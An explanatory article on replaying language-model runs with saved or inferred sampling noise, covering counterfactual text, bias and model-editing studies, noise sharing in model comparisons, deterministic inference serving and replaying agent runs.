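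They measured how far each new ending was from the old one by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length. For both models, replayed endings were closer to the original on average than endings generated with new noise, across a range of temperatures and with top-k or top-p sampling. Ministral's endings differed more from the originals than Llama's did, with both reused and new noise. In a test on Llama, an inverse-transform sampler also gave closer endings when it reused its noise, though not as close as the Gumbel-max sampler's.

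A formula that de Mijolla and colleagues prove for the Gumbel-max sampler helps to explain these results. If token k has probability p_k in one run and q_k in the other, and both runs use the same noise, then

```
P(both pick k) = p_k q_k / ( p_k q_k + sum over other tokens i of max(p_i q_k, q_i p_k) )
```

In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C had probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under one prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under another. The formula gives a probability of 0.2 that both runs pick A, 3/13 that both pick B and 0.2 that both pick C, so they agree about 63 per cent of the time. With independent noise they would agree 29 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5).

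The edit distances therefore confirm that the sampler works as designed on real text. They are not evidence that the replayed ending is the true counterfactual, because it would be the true counterfactual even if it had nothing in common with the original ending.

### Changing the sex of an invented person

Chatzi and colleagues also used replays to look for bias. They asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people. Each record listed age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. The models did not always produce 50 records, and after removing people with no income the researchers had 114 records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed the sex in a record and replayed what followed.

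To measure the total effect of sex on income, they let the model rewrite everything after the changed word, including the occupation. To measure the direct effect, they kept the rest of the text before the income unchanged and let the model rewrite only from the income onwards.

In Llama's records, men and women had exactly the same median income. Yet changing a man to a woman in a replay usually lowered the income or left it the same, and changing a woman to a man usually raised it or left it the same. This can happen even when the medians are equal. Suppose three men earn $40,000, $50,000 and $70,000, and three women earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. Both medians are $50,000, but changing the best-paid man to a woman might lower the income from $70,000 to $60,000.

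Changing the race in Ministral's records also changed education and occupation. People the model had described as American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander would have had more education, on average, if they had been any other race, while Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their jobs would have shifted from science and technology towards the humanities.

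Runs with fresh random numbers would also reveal an average effect of this kind, though it would usually take more of them. Unlike fresh runs, replays also show which particular records would have changed.

The total effect varied more from record to record than the direct effect, perhaps partly because of misaligned noise. If the new occupation is a token longer than the old one, the income gets different noise and may change for that reason alone. The replay would still correctly show what the program would output, but few people would call the result an effect of sex. Measuring the direct effect avoids most of this problem because nothing between sex and income changes. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since all the people in a model's records came from three lists, and the model had the earlier people in its context when it wrote the later ones.

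### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Most existing text comes without a record of its noise. For such cases, Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise at random from the values that could have produced the text. This requires the original context and the model's probabilities at every position. A text could have come from many different sets of noise, and the method draws each with the probability it has given the text. For one token, it works like this:

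1. Draw the winning total, meaning the log-probability plus the noise of the token that appears in the text.
2. Draw a total for every other token, on condition that it is lower than the winning one.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total. What remains is its noise.

In the three-token example, the model produced B when the probabilities of A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the first step gives a winning total of 0.5. The logarithm of 0.3 is about −1.2, so B's noise is 1.7. C's log-probability is about −1.6, so its noise could be anything up to 2.1. If the other prompt changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, B's total is still 0.5, and C needs noise above 1.2 to beat it. The counterfactual token is therefore B if the second step gave C noise of 0.8, and C if it gave 1.6. Over many repetitions, B comes up 10 times in 13, as in the race calculation.

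After inferring the noise at every position, Ravfogel and colleagues run the altered model with that noise. If the new text is longer than the original, they draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. Engineers can alter a network's weights to change one fact it reproduces, or steer its activations to change one trait, hoping everything else stays the same. To test whether it does, the researchers gave an unaltered model the first five words of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences and had it generate up to 25 more tokens for each. They inferred the noise behind each continuation, then replayed that noise in the altered model.

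The unaltered model reproduces its own continuation exactly when run with the inferred noise, so any difference must come from the alteration. Fresh noise would make even an alteration that did nothing appear to change most of the sentences.

The most precise technique tested was MEMIT, which makes a small change to selected weights. One edit to GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and a separate edit moved the native home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Few of the Wikipedia sentences were about the Louvre or koalas, but the replayed continuations still differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent. Steering and instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, changed the continuations more. In one case, the original Llama 3 called an Egyptian athlete a weightlifter, and the instruction-trained version called him a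 squash player.

Comparing the token probabilities of the altered and unaltered models along the same text would also reveal side effects, without any assumption about the sampler. Replays have the advantage of showing the effects as text people can read, but one changed token can alter the rest of the sentence, so a large edit distance may come from a small change in the probabilities.

Ravfogel and colleagues also collected 75 sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change, all of which GPT2-XL had written with the Louvre in Paris. They inferred the noise behind each sentence and replayed it in the edited model. The new sentences placed the Louvre in Rome in 54.6 per cent of cases and still in Paris in 45.4 per cent.

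The 45.4 per cent figure comes from sentences that the researchers selected because the original model had written "Paris". The noise behind those sentences tends to favour that word, so the figure doesn't measure how often the edited model writes "Paris" in general. Suppose the edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.6 to 0.2, raises that of "Rome" from 0.1 to 0.6, and lowers the total for other places from 0.3 to 0.2. With fresh noise, the edited model writes "Paris" a fifth of the time. By the formula above, it writes "Paris" in a third of the replays of sentences that originally had it. The replay share is the right figure for what would have happened to those sentences, but measuring how well the edit works on new text requires fresh noise.

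Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from Paris in 1308 to Rome in 1108, and its founder became a pope. Ravfogel and colleagues interpret such changes as either side effects of the edit or accidental associations in the model between places and other details. But some may be reasonable, since even the unedited model might mention a pope once the sentence contains "Rome". Putting "Rome" into the original sentence and replaying the rest in the unedited model, as Chatzi and colleagues do with their edits, would show how much of the change comes from the word and how much from the edited weights.

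### One answer or a range of answers

With recorded noise, a replay gives one counterfactual text, and anyone who repeats it on the same software should get that text again. With inferred noise, each repetition draws new values and may give a different text. The result is therefore a sample from the texts that this run might have produced, and a single one of them can be misleading. If the earlier question about token B concerned a real run, one draw of inferred noise would give the wrong token more than a third of the time even if the true sampler were Gumbel-max. (The truth is B with probability 10/13, and so is the draw, so they disagree with probability 2 × 10/13 × 3/13, or about 36 per cent.)

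The uncertainty usually grows with the length of the text, because each position adds a guess and a wrong guess changes the context for every later position. There is no uncertainty at positions where the change leaves the probabilities unchanged. A researcher who has only the finished text can draw many sets of noise and report the results as probabilities ("the altered model would have refused in 80 of 100 draws").

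Inferred noise also depends on the assumption that the original sampler used a form of Gumbel-max. This may hold quite often, since Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) state in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that PyTorch's default routine for sampling from a list of probabilities does so.

### Noise for texts that no model wrote

Ravfogel and colleagues' method produces noise for any text, including text written by a person. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use this in *Gumbel Machine* to help students. A good example essay may be so unlike a student's own work that it is hard to learn from, so they wanted an improved version of what the student had written.

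One method treats a student's text as if a language model had produced it and infers the Gumbel noise that would have led to that text. It then asks the model for a version that would earn a different score, and replays the noise at reduced strength. The main tests multiplied the noise by 0.1 for summaries of reading passages and by 0.05 for longer essays. Multiplying Gumbel noise by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1, so the second run doesn't use the same sampler settings as the imagined first one. The reduced noise is best thought of as a way to control how similar the new version is to the original.

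It does work as such a control. McNichols and colleagues first trained the model on graded student writing, then measured similarity (one minus the edit distance) and how well the new scores matched the intended ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| | Similarity | Match with intended score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, without the student's noise | 0.324 | 0.688 |
| Summaries, with it | 0.391 | 0.668 |
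| Essays, without the student's noise | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Essays, with it | 0.477 | 0.404 |

For summaries, reusing the noise brought the new text somewhat closer to the student's with almost no downside. For essays, it brought the text much closer but made it less likely to earn the intended score. Four evaluators with teaching experience compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. In each pair, one summary was made with the student's noise and the other by a model told to make minimal edits. When the evaluators saw a difference in similarity, they found the noise-based version closer to the original 62 per cent of the time, but they didn't find it more useful overall.

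McNichols and colleagues state that these counterfactuals apply to a stand-in model, not to the student's own writing process. Students plan, go back and revise, and they don't use a random number generator to choose their next word. The replay of Lyra's story started from a real run, but the run here is imaginary. The rewritten essay is therefore not evidence of what the student would have written after better teaching, though it may still be a good example to learn from.

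### Comparing two models with the same noise

To compare models fairly, Corvelo Benz and colleagues keep the prompt and the noise fixed and change the model. If someone tests two identical copies of a model on the same questions, one copy will usually score higher by luck, and it takes many answers to establish that they are equally good. If both copies use the same noise, they give the same answers, so the tie is immediately obvious. Both models write their answers from the first token, so using the same seed is enough. The models must share a vocabulary, since the noise has one number for each token in it.

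Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model answers correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. The average difference between their scores is 0.1 whether or not they share noise. With independent noise, the variance of the difference is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49. With shared Gumbel noise, the better model is right whenever the other one is, so the difference is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The number of answers needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so sharing noise reduces that number by about 80 per cent.

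Savings were smaller on real tests. To compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40 per cent fewer answers for the same precision when the models shared noise. The saving reached 75 per cent for very similar models, but sharing noise made no difference for very different ones because their scores were hardly correlated.

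Sharing noise can also change which model ranks first when judges choose the better of two answers. In the two-answer example, the better model wins 30 per cent of comparisons with independent noise and loses 20 per cent, and the rest are ties. With shared noise, it wins 10 per cent and never loses. Wins exceed losses by 10 percentage points in both cases, but the win rates differ, and with three or more models this can change the ranking. In an experiment with 500 user questions and GPT-4o as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent noise. With shared noise, the uncompressed model alone ranked first.

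Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some apparent advantages in existing rankings may come from randomness, but a ranking with shared noise isn't automatically more accurate. How the answers are paired doesn't affect a model's average score, which is an intervention quantity, but it does affect a win rate. With shared noise, the win rate therefore also depends on the sampler. People who use two chatbots side by side get answers with independent noise, so the ordinary win rate seems better for predicting which one they will prefer.

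### From one run to a general claim

A replay with recorded noise can show how one change would have altered a particular run. For example, it can show that this run would have ended with a reunion if the story's first sentence had named the captain Maeve. That claim needs no statistical test because it has no sampling error. But it covers only one context, one change, one draw of noise and one sampler, so it doesn't show that the model writes happier stories about captains called Maeve, or that another run from the same prompt would have changed at all.

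To learn about the prompt in general, researchers have to repeat the replay with many draws of noise. Suppose they generate 100 stories about Lyra and replay each one with Maeve. 15 sad endings become happy, 15 happy endings become sad, and the other 70 stay the same kind. Changing the name has no average effect on endings, but it changes the kind of ending in 30 of the 100 runs. Even if it had changed none of them, the true share of runs that the name would affect could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

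All 100 stories come from one prompt, and in a detective story the name might matter more or have the opposite effect. Measuring its effect in other contexts requires a sample of prompts, because drawing more random numbers for the same prompt doesn't help. The result will apply only to prompts like those in the sample.

The same limits would apply to an investigation of a harmful answer. Suppose a chatbot explained how to make a dangerous substance, but it refuses when the run is replayed without one sentence of its hidden instructions. The investigators can conclude that, without the sentence, this user would not have received that answer in that run. They can't yet conclude that deleting the sentence will make the service safer, because the sentence may have prevented ten other harmful answers for each one it allowed. Only tests on many other requests would show whether it did.

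## How exactly a run can be repeated

The simplest replay changes nothing. Someone runs the same weights on the same context with the saved random numbers and checks whether the original text comes back. In theory it must, because the weights, context and random numbers determine every token, but on ordinary servers it often doesn't, even at temperature zero, where the sampler needs no random numbers.

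### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round most fractions to a fixed number of digits after each step, so a sum can depend on the order in which the machine adds. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes a token's score by adding 10.0, 0.04, 0.04 and −5.00:

```
one after another:  10.0 + 0.04 → 10.0    10.0 + 0.04 → 10.0     10.0 − 5.00 = 5.00
in two halves:      10.0 + 0.04 → 10.0    0.04 − 5.00 = −4.96    10.0 − 4.96 = 5.04
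```

The exact sum is 5.08. If a rival token scores 5.02, it wins when the numbers are added in the first order and loses when they are added in the second. Real machines usually keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, and the same thing happens when two tokens are nearly tied.

The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip with two processors. When a batch contains one request, the program splits each sum into two halves, one per processor, to keep both busy. When the batch contains four requests, each processor has enough work to add whole sums from start to finish. The number of other people using the server at that moment can therefore affect which token is chosen.

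Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes the common explanation that repeated runs differ because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The company's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. The operations that a language model uses to write text are also repeatable, provided the whole batch is the same. A user can't arrange that, because the rest of the batch consists of other people's requests.

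### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The same researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. With ordinary code they got 80 different texts. The most common one came up 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

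The researchers next used batch-invariant code, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. To measure the slowdown, they generated 1,000 short texts with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. This took 26 seconds with ordinary code, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after they improved one component.

A rounding difference rarely changes any given token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again under a varying load. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately. A longer answer is also more likely to contain a change because it has more tokens. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of changing, an answer of 500 tokens has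 a 39 per cent chance of at least one change.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), running 150 prompts in batches of four instead of singly changed 104 of the texts within 128 tokens. In *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers to just 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 per cent. The final answer to a maths problem often stays the same when the wording of the solution changes.

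### Models that choose between experts

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers of such a model, a router picks a few subnetworks, called experts, to process each token, so a rounding difference can change which experts are used. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) compared batched with single requests on the Moonlight model and found that the router chose the same set of experts for 94 per cent of prompt tokens, counted separately in each layer. Agreement was almost the same, 94.9 per cent, when the paper compared processing a single request all at once with processing it in steps.

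In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) tested how far the order of addition alone can change a text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses six routed experts per token, so there are 720 orders in which to add their outputs. Swapping the first two makes no difference, which leaves 360. Zhu tried all 360 at one layer, after a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend phoned yesterday". The continuation was about layoffs for 202 of the orders, hiring for 113 and something else for 45.

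This happened with a way of rounding that Zhu introduced for the experiment. In a related test with rounding that matched the software's own, changing the order of addition left all 192 texts unchanged. The order can thus change the subject of a text, but we can't tell from the experiment how often that happens in ordinary use.

### Deterministic serving

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, now offer deterministic modes. DeepSeek has also written batch-invariant code for its own models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the loss of speed is minimal.

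The slowdown can be much larger. Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. These modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary ones. Their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps most of the fast code and only prevents the batch from affecting which version of it runs.

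Gond and colleagues point out that a slow mode also affects people who don't need it. Their server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 if even one of them had to be deterministic. They propose generating tokens at full speed, then recomputing the recent ones in a fixed order and regenerating from the first one that differs. More than half of the requests needed no regeneration.

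At a positive temperature, the sampler's random numbers have to repeat as well. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random numbers repeat and batch-invariant serving makes the arithmetic repeat. But requests change position in a batch as others finish, so if the software assigns random numbers by position, a request may get different ones on the second run. Zhao and colleagues assign them by request. They tested this on three large models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, by running 32 prompts singly and then together at temperature 0.6, and all the tokens matched. They generated at most eight tokens per prompt, too few to detect the split in the Feynman answers, but the tokens' log-probabilities also matched exactly, which is stronger evidence than matching tokens alone.

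A deterministic mode that works for one model can fail for another. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a system as deterministic if requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always get scores that are identical to the last bit, however the server processes them. They measured how often vLLM's scores matched when they varied one aspect of the processing at a time:

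| What varied | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant mode | Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| How the software divided up the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Whether earlier text was the model's output or part of the prompt | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of stored results from another request | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

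Most mismatches in the last bit don't change the chosen token. Still, the third row matters for replays that start in the middle of an answer. The model first wrote the earlier text one token at a time, but a replay often supplies that text as a prompt, and the software processes many prompt tokens at once. That alone can change the arithmetic, even on a machine with no other users. Qin and colleagues built a system that matched in every test they ran, and proved mathematically that it should, though it is slower than vLLM's ordinary mode.

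These guarantees also assume that the hardware and software stay the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of chip, software version and number format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept the same program but replaced the component that computes attention, and the text changed for 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. Anyone who wants to replay a run later therefore needs a record of the hardware and software as well as the random numbers.

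Deterministic serving also has to be on during the original run. If someone turns it on only for the replays, the replays will match each other, but they may all differ from the original.

### Replaying the unaltered run as a control

In the earlier example of the dangerous answer, the chatbot refused when investigators replayed the run without one sentence of its hidden instructions. Removing the sentence may have caused the refusal. But a different mix of requests on the server could also have caused it, if the first token of an answer and the first token of a refusal were almost equally likely.

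In the causal model of a run, the server's arithmetic acts as another background variable. The equation for the token probabilities becomes

```
D_i = f(S_{i-1}, V_i)
```

where V_i stands for how the server grouped the additions at step i. The investigators' replay keeps the sampler's noise, U, but gets a new V. It therefore answers a counterfactual question as far as the sampler is concerned, but averaging over many such replays would only answer an intervention question as far as the server's load is concerned.

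The remedy is to replay the unaltered run as a control. If the replay doesn't produce the harmful answer with the sentence still in place, the investigators can't attribute the refusal to removing the sentence. *Vega-Fafnir* includes such a control. Repeating 60 of the single-prompt runs changed none of them, so the 104 changes in batches of four came from the batching. With 60 repeats, the true rate of change could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

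If a long answer sampled at a positive temperature is reproduced word for word, the investigators almost certainly have the right weights, context and random numbers. A matching verdict alone is much weaker evidence, because a model that refuses nine times in ten will usually refuse again even with the wrong random numbers.

But a successful control doesn't show that the altered run is stable. The original answer may contain no close choices, while the altered one has a near tie at its first token. The investigators should therefore repeat both versions, alternating between them so that a busy hour on the server doesn't affect only one. Suppose the harmful answer returns in all 20 replays with the sentence, and the chatbot refuses in 12 of 20 without it. The sentence clearly matters, but whether this particular run would have ended in a refusal without it depends on the server load at the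 time, which nobody recorded. The investigators can only report that, without the sentence, the chatbot would have refused about 60 per cent of the time under loads like those they tested.

The control also can't separate the effect of a change's meaning from the effect of its length. Removing a sentence shortens the prompt, which may regroup the additions. In *Vega-Fafnir*, padding to a multiple of 64 (adding filler that the network is supposed to ignore) changed 102 of the 150 texts. Investigators could check for this by making other cuts of the same length that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the chatbot also refuses after those.

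If the control fails, the cause may be hard to find. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent 100 requests to a commercial service and repeated them exactly the next day. The model answered 22 of them differently, although the service returned the same configuration information both times. In a later test, answers agreed about as often on the same day (80.5 per cent) as a day later (80.0 per cent), so an overnight update is an unlikely explanation. Median agreement at four providers ranged from 74 to 88 per cent.

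Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was close to a worst case. The model had to rank ten candidates, many of them almost equally good, and any difference in the order counted as a disagreement. They also ran a model on their own server with batch-invariant code. It repeated its answers well when the server was quiet, but disagreements became 8.4 times as frequent under load. Variations like those Qin and colleagues measured, such as a change in how the software divides up a prompt, might explain the increase.

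### Who can repeat a run

How closely someone can repeat a run depends largely on who operates the model:

| | Open weights on one's own machine | Developer with full logs | Outside user of a closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | All of it | All of it | The user's own part, and the answer |
| Weights | A saved copy | Available while the company keeps them | Whatever the service runs that day |
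| Random numbers | Easy to save | Available if the service saved them | A seed at most |
| Other requests in the batch | None, if run singly | Known if logged | Unknown |
| Token probabilities | All | All | Some or none |

People with their own machine can avoid the effects of other users' requests by running one request at a time, though this is slower. A developer could in principle keep the load the same by replaying everyone's requests with their original timing. That would mean storing and rerunning other people's conversations, so it is probably practical only on a small test server.

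Outside users have to rely on what the provider offers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed that would give "(mostly) consistent outputs". OpenAI has since archived the page. In its documentation on reproducible output, as of December 2025, Microsoft promises only a "best effort" and states that determinism isn't guaranteed.

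Both companies also return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration. Outputs may change when the fingerprint does, but an unchanged fingerprint is little reassurance, since Zhu and Zhang found that it didn't predict how well answers repeated. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving the raw outputs, which preserves what the model wrote even if the run can't be repeated.

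Some services don't let users set a seed or a temperature. Amazon's Bedrock service offers no seed through its Converse interface, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejects a temperature setting there, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026). *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models also reject the setting, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it. An ignored setting is worse for researchers than a rejected one, because they may believe they have removed the sampling randomness when they haven't.

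As of May 2026, OpenAI's reference for chat requests includes an option to return the log-probability of each output token. This can help a user spot close choices. For example, a log-probability of about −0.7 means the token had a probability of about one half, so another token may have been nearly as likely. These log-probabilities aren't enough to infer the Gumbel noise behind a finished text, because that also requires the probabilities of all the tokens the sampler didn't choose.

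Users may not know the full context either. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced healthcare versions of its models, with a harness (software around the model) designed for clinical questions. Such software may add hidden instructions that users cannot save.

Even the model may no longer be available. OpenAI regularly changes which model the name "chat-latest" refers to. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) planned to test an open-weight model through a hosting company, but the company withdrew it before testing could start. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could still have run it. Google retired gemini-3-pro-preview in March 2026, so *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) had to use its successor when repeating a physics test at a different temperature. The paper could still compare average scores, but nobody without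 the old weights can find out what the retired model would have written in one of the earlier runs at the new temperature.

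## Replaying agents that act on an outside world

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a shop's order system or a command line. The model writes an action, software carries it out, and the result enters the context before the model writes again. Saved weights and random numbers are not enough to replay an altered run, because part of the context comes from outside the model.

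Suppose someone asks an agent for a cheap weekend by the sea. The agent looks up flights to Lisbon, finds one for £120 and books it. The user later wonders what the agent would have done in that run if the request had been for a quiet weekend. As long as the agent takes the same actions as before, the replay can reuse the recorded results. But if the agent now looks up flights to Porto, the record has no price for them. Today's price may differ from the price at the time, which depended on how many other people were booking and on many other things that nobody recorded. The original booking also took a seat, so the airline's system is no longer in the state the agent found it in.

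### Agent and environment as one causal model

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, put the agent and its surroundings into a single structural causal model. Their agent manages a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, the agent turns it into settings for a base station, the network runs with those settings and returns measurements, and the agent writes a report. In slightly simplified notation:

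```
A = g(X, U_A)            action, from the prompt
Z = f(A, U_Z)            the network's response, from the action
Y = r(X, A, Z, U_Y)      report, from all of these
```

U_A and U_Y are the Gumbel noise behind the model's tokens, which the agent's software can save. U_Z covers everything besides the settings that affects the measurements, such as fading signals and the moments at which phones request data. On a real network nobody can save U_Z, so Farzaneh and colleagues use a simulator as f and infer the noise from what the network did. To find out what the operator would have read after a different request, they do the following:

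1. Save U_A and U_Y during the original run.
2. Infer U_Z from the original settings and measurements.
3. Replay the choice of settings with the new prompt and the saved U_A.
4. Run the simulator with the new settings and the inferred U_Z.
5. Replay the report with the new prompt, settings and measurements, and the saved U_Y.

A toy case shows why the second step is worth the trouble. Suppose interference near a base station is equally likely to be weak or strong, and each phone gets these speeds in megabits per second (the figures are invented):

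| | Weak interference | Strong interference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 phones | 8 | 4 |
| 10 phones | 4 | 2 |

The original run had five phones and a speed of 4, so the interference was strong. With ten phones on that occasion, the speed would have been 2. If the operator instead tries ten phones on the real network another day, the speed will be 4 half the time, because the interference may be different that day. Testing on the real network therefore gives a worse answer than an accurate simulator would.

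Real measurements rarely determine the noise exactly. Farzaneh and colleagues ran their simulator many times with different settings and known noise, and trained a small neural network to estimate which noise values were likely to have produced a given result. For each counterfactual, they drew one noise value from that estimate, much as Ravfogel and colleagues drew Gumbel noise for a finished text.

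### A test on an emulated network

GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of prompts for the experiment. The two prompts in a pair asked for the same trial of a base station with some details changed: the number of phones, the traffic per phone, the length of the trial or the rule for sharing capacity. Llama 3 8B-Instruct was the agent. The researchers compared their method with a fresh run of the network under the new prompt and with a fresh run of the simulator. They measured how far each was from the true counterfactual in 100 test cases:

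| | Inferred noise, simulator | Fresh run of the network | Fresh run of the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput: average error | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Throughput: peak correlation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Throughput: error in share of time above 5 Mbit/s | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Delay: average error | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Delay: peak correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Delay: error in share of time above 15 milliseconds | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

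GPT-4 compared the written reports with the true one and picked the closest. It chose the report based on inferred noise in 92 of 100 cases and the report from a fresh run of the network in the other 8.

These figures support the argument from the toy case. Even on a real network, a fresh run only estimates the effect of an intervention. Its results were further from the true counterfactual than those of a simplified simulation that accounted for what had happened.

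But the researchers could know the true counterfactual only because their "real" network was itself a program, the network simulator ns-3, with a random seed. They reran it under the new prompt with the same seed. An actual city network has no seed, so nobody could fill in the table above for one. The test was also fairly easy for the method, since the simulator it used was a simpler version of the same program. It had the same layout of base station and phones but left out rapid signal fading and small irregularities in the data queues.

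Farzaneh and colleagues tested how the simulator's quality affected the errors. The errors fell as they added shadowing (slow changes in signal strength) and rapid fading, with most of the improvement coming early. At the highest quality level, the simulator had the same dynamics as the emulated network, but some error remained because the noise was still a guess. A simulator of a real city would have both an imperfect f and an uncertain U_Z, and there would be no emulator to use for measuring the combined error.

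Even with a seed, the true counterfactual depends on how the program assigns its random numbers. If it draws them from one sequence for all phones, adding a sixth phone may change the numbers the other five receive, just as an extra word can shift the noise in a replayed story.

### Sets of candidate answers

One draw of inferred noise can be wrong, so Farzaneh and colleagues also produce a set of candidate reports and guarantee that most such sets contain a good one. They draw the network's noise repeatedly and generate a report from each draw. They add a report to the set if its quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to those already there. Generation stops once the best score in the set passes another threshold.

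The guarantee comes from how they choose the thresholds. They take cases for which they know the true counterfactual report, try many settings of the thresholds, and count how often the resulting set contains no acceptable report, with a language model deciding what is acceptable. For a setting that misses in N of n cases, they calculate

```
p = sum over k = 0 to N of  C(n, k) × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n − k)
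```

where ε is the miss rate they are willing to tolerate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. This is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly ε. With 150 cases and a tolerated rate of 10 per cent, we would expect 15 misses. A setting that missed only 7 times has p = 0.014, which is good evidence that its true miss rate is below 10 per cent.

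Testing more settings makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so each must meet a stricter requirement. With ten settings and 95 per cent confidence overall, the Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.005, which allows each setting at most 5 misses. If no setting qualifies, the method returns no set.

The experiments used half of the 300 pairs for calibration and half for testing. The average miss rate stayed close to the tolerated rate, and the method generated fewer unnecessary reports than a method that always generates a fixed number of reports.

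The guarantee applies to the average over many cases like those used for calibration, so an operator can't conclude that the set for one run has a 90 per cent chance of containing the right report. Calibration also requires true counterfactuals, which came from rerunning the emulator with its original seed. A real network would provide none. An operator could apply thresholds calibrated on an emulator to a real network, but the guarantee would hold only if the two behaved alike in the relevant respects.

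### Restarting an agent from a saved state

Many agents work in environments that their developers can save and restore, such as a folder of code or a test database. Developers use this to find out which step made a long task fail, by restoring an earlier state, changing a step and rerunning the agent. A person or another language model could also read the log and name the step. *DoVer* (2025), which presents a tool for correcting agents through such reruns, calls a diagnosis from logs an "untested hypothesis" until someone checks it by running the agent.

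*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method that replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the later steps and looks for a small change that turns failure into success. Such a success could be luck, though, if the agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any change.

To remove the luck, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added a placebo. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Everything in it is deterministic. To return to the moment before a given step, their program repeats all the recorded actions from the start and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. The test then runs like this:

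1. A language model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step.
2. The program restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues on its own five times.
4. For the placebo, the program restores the same state, carries out the agent's original action, and lets it continue five times.
5. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

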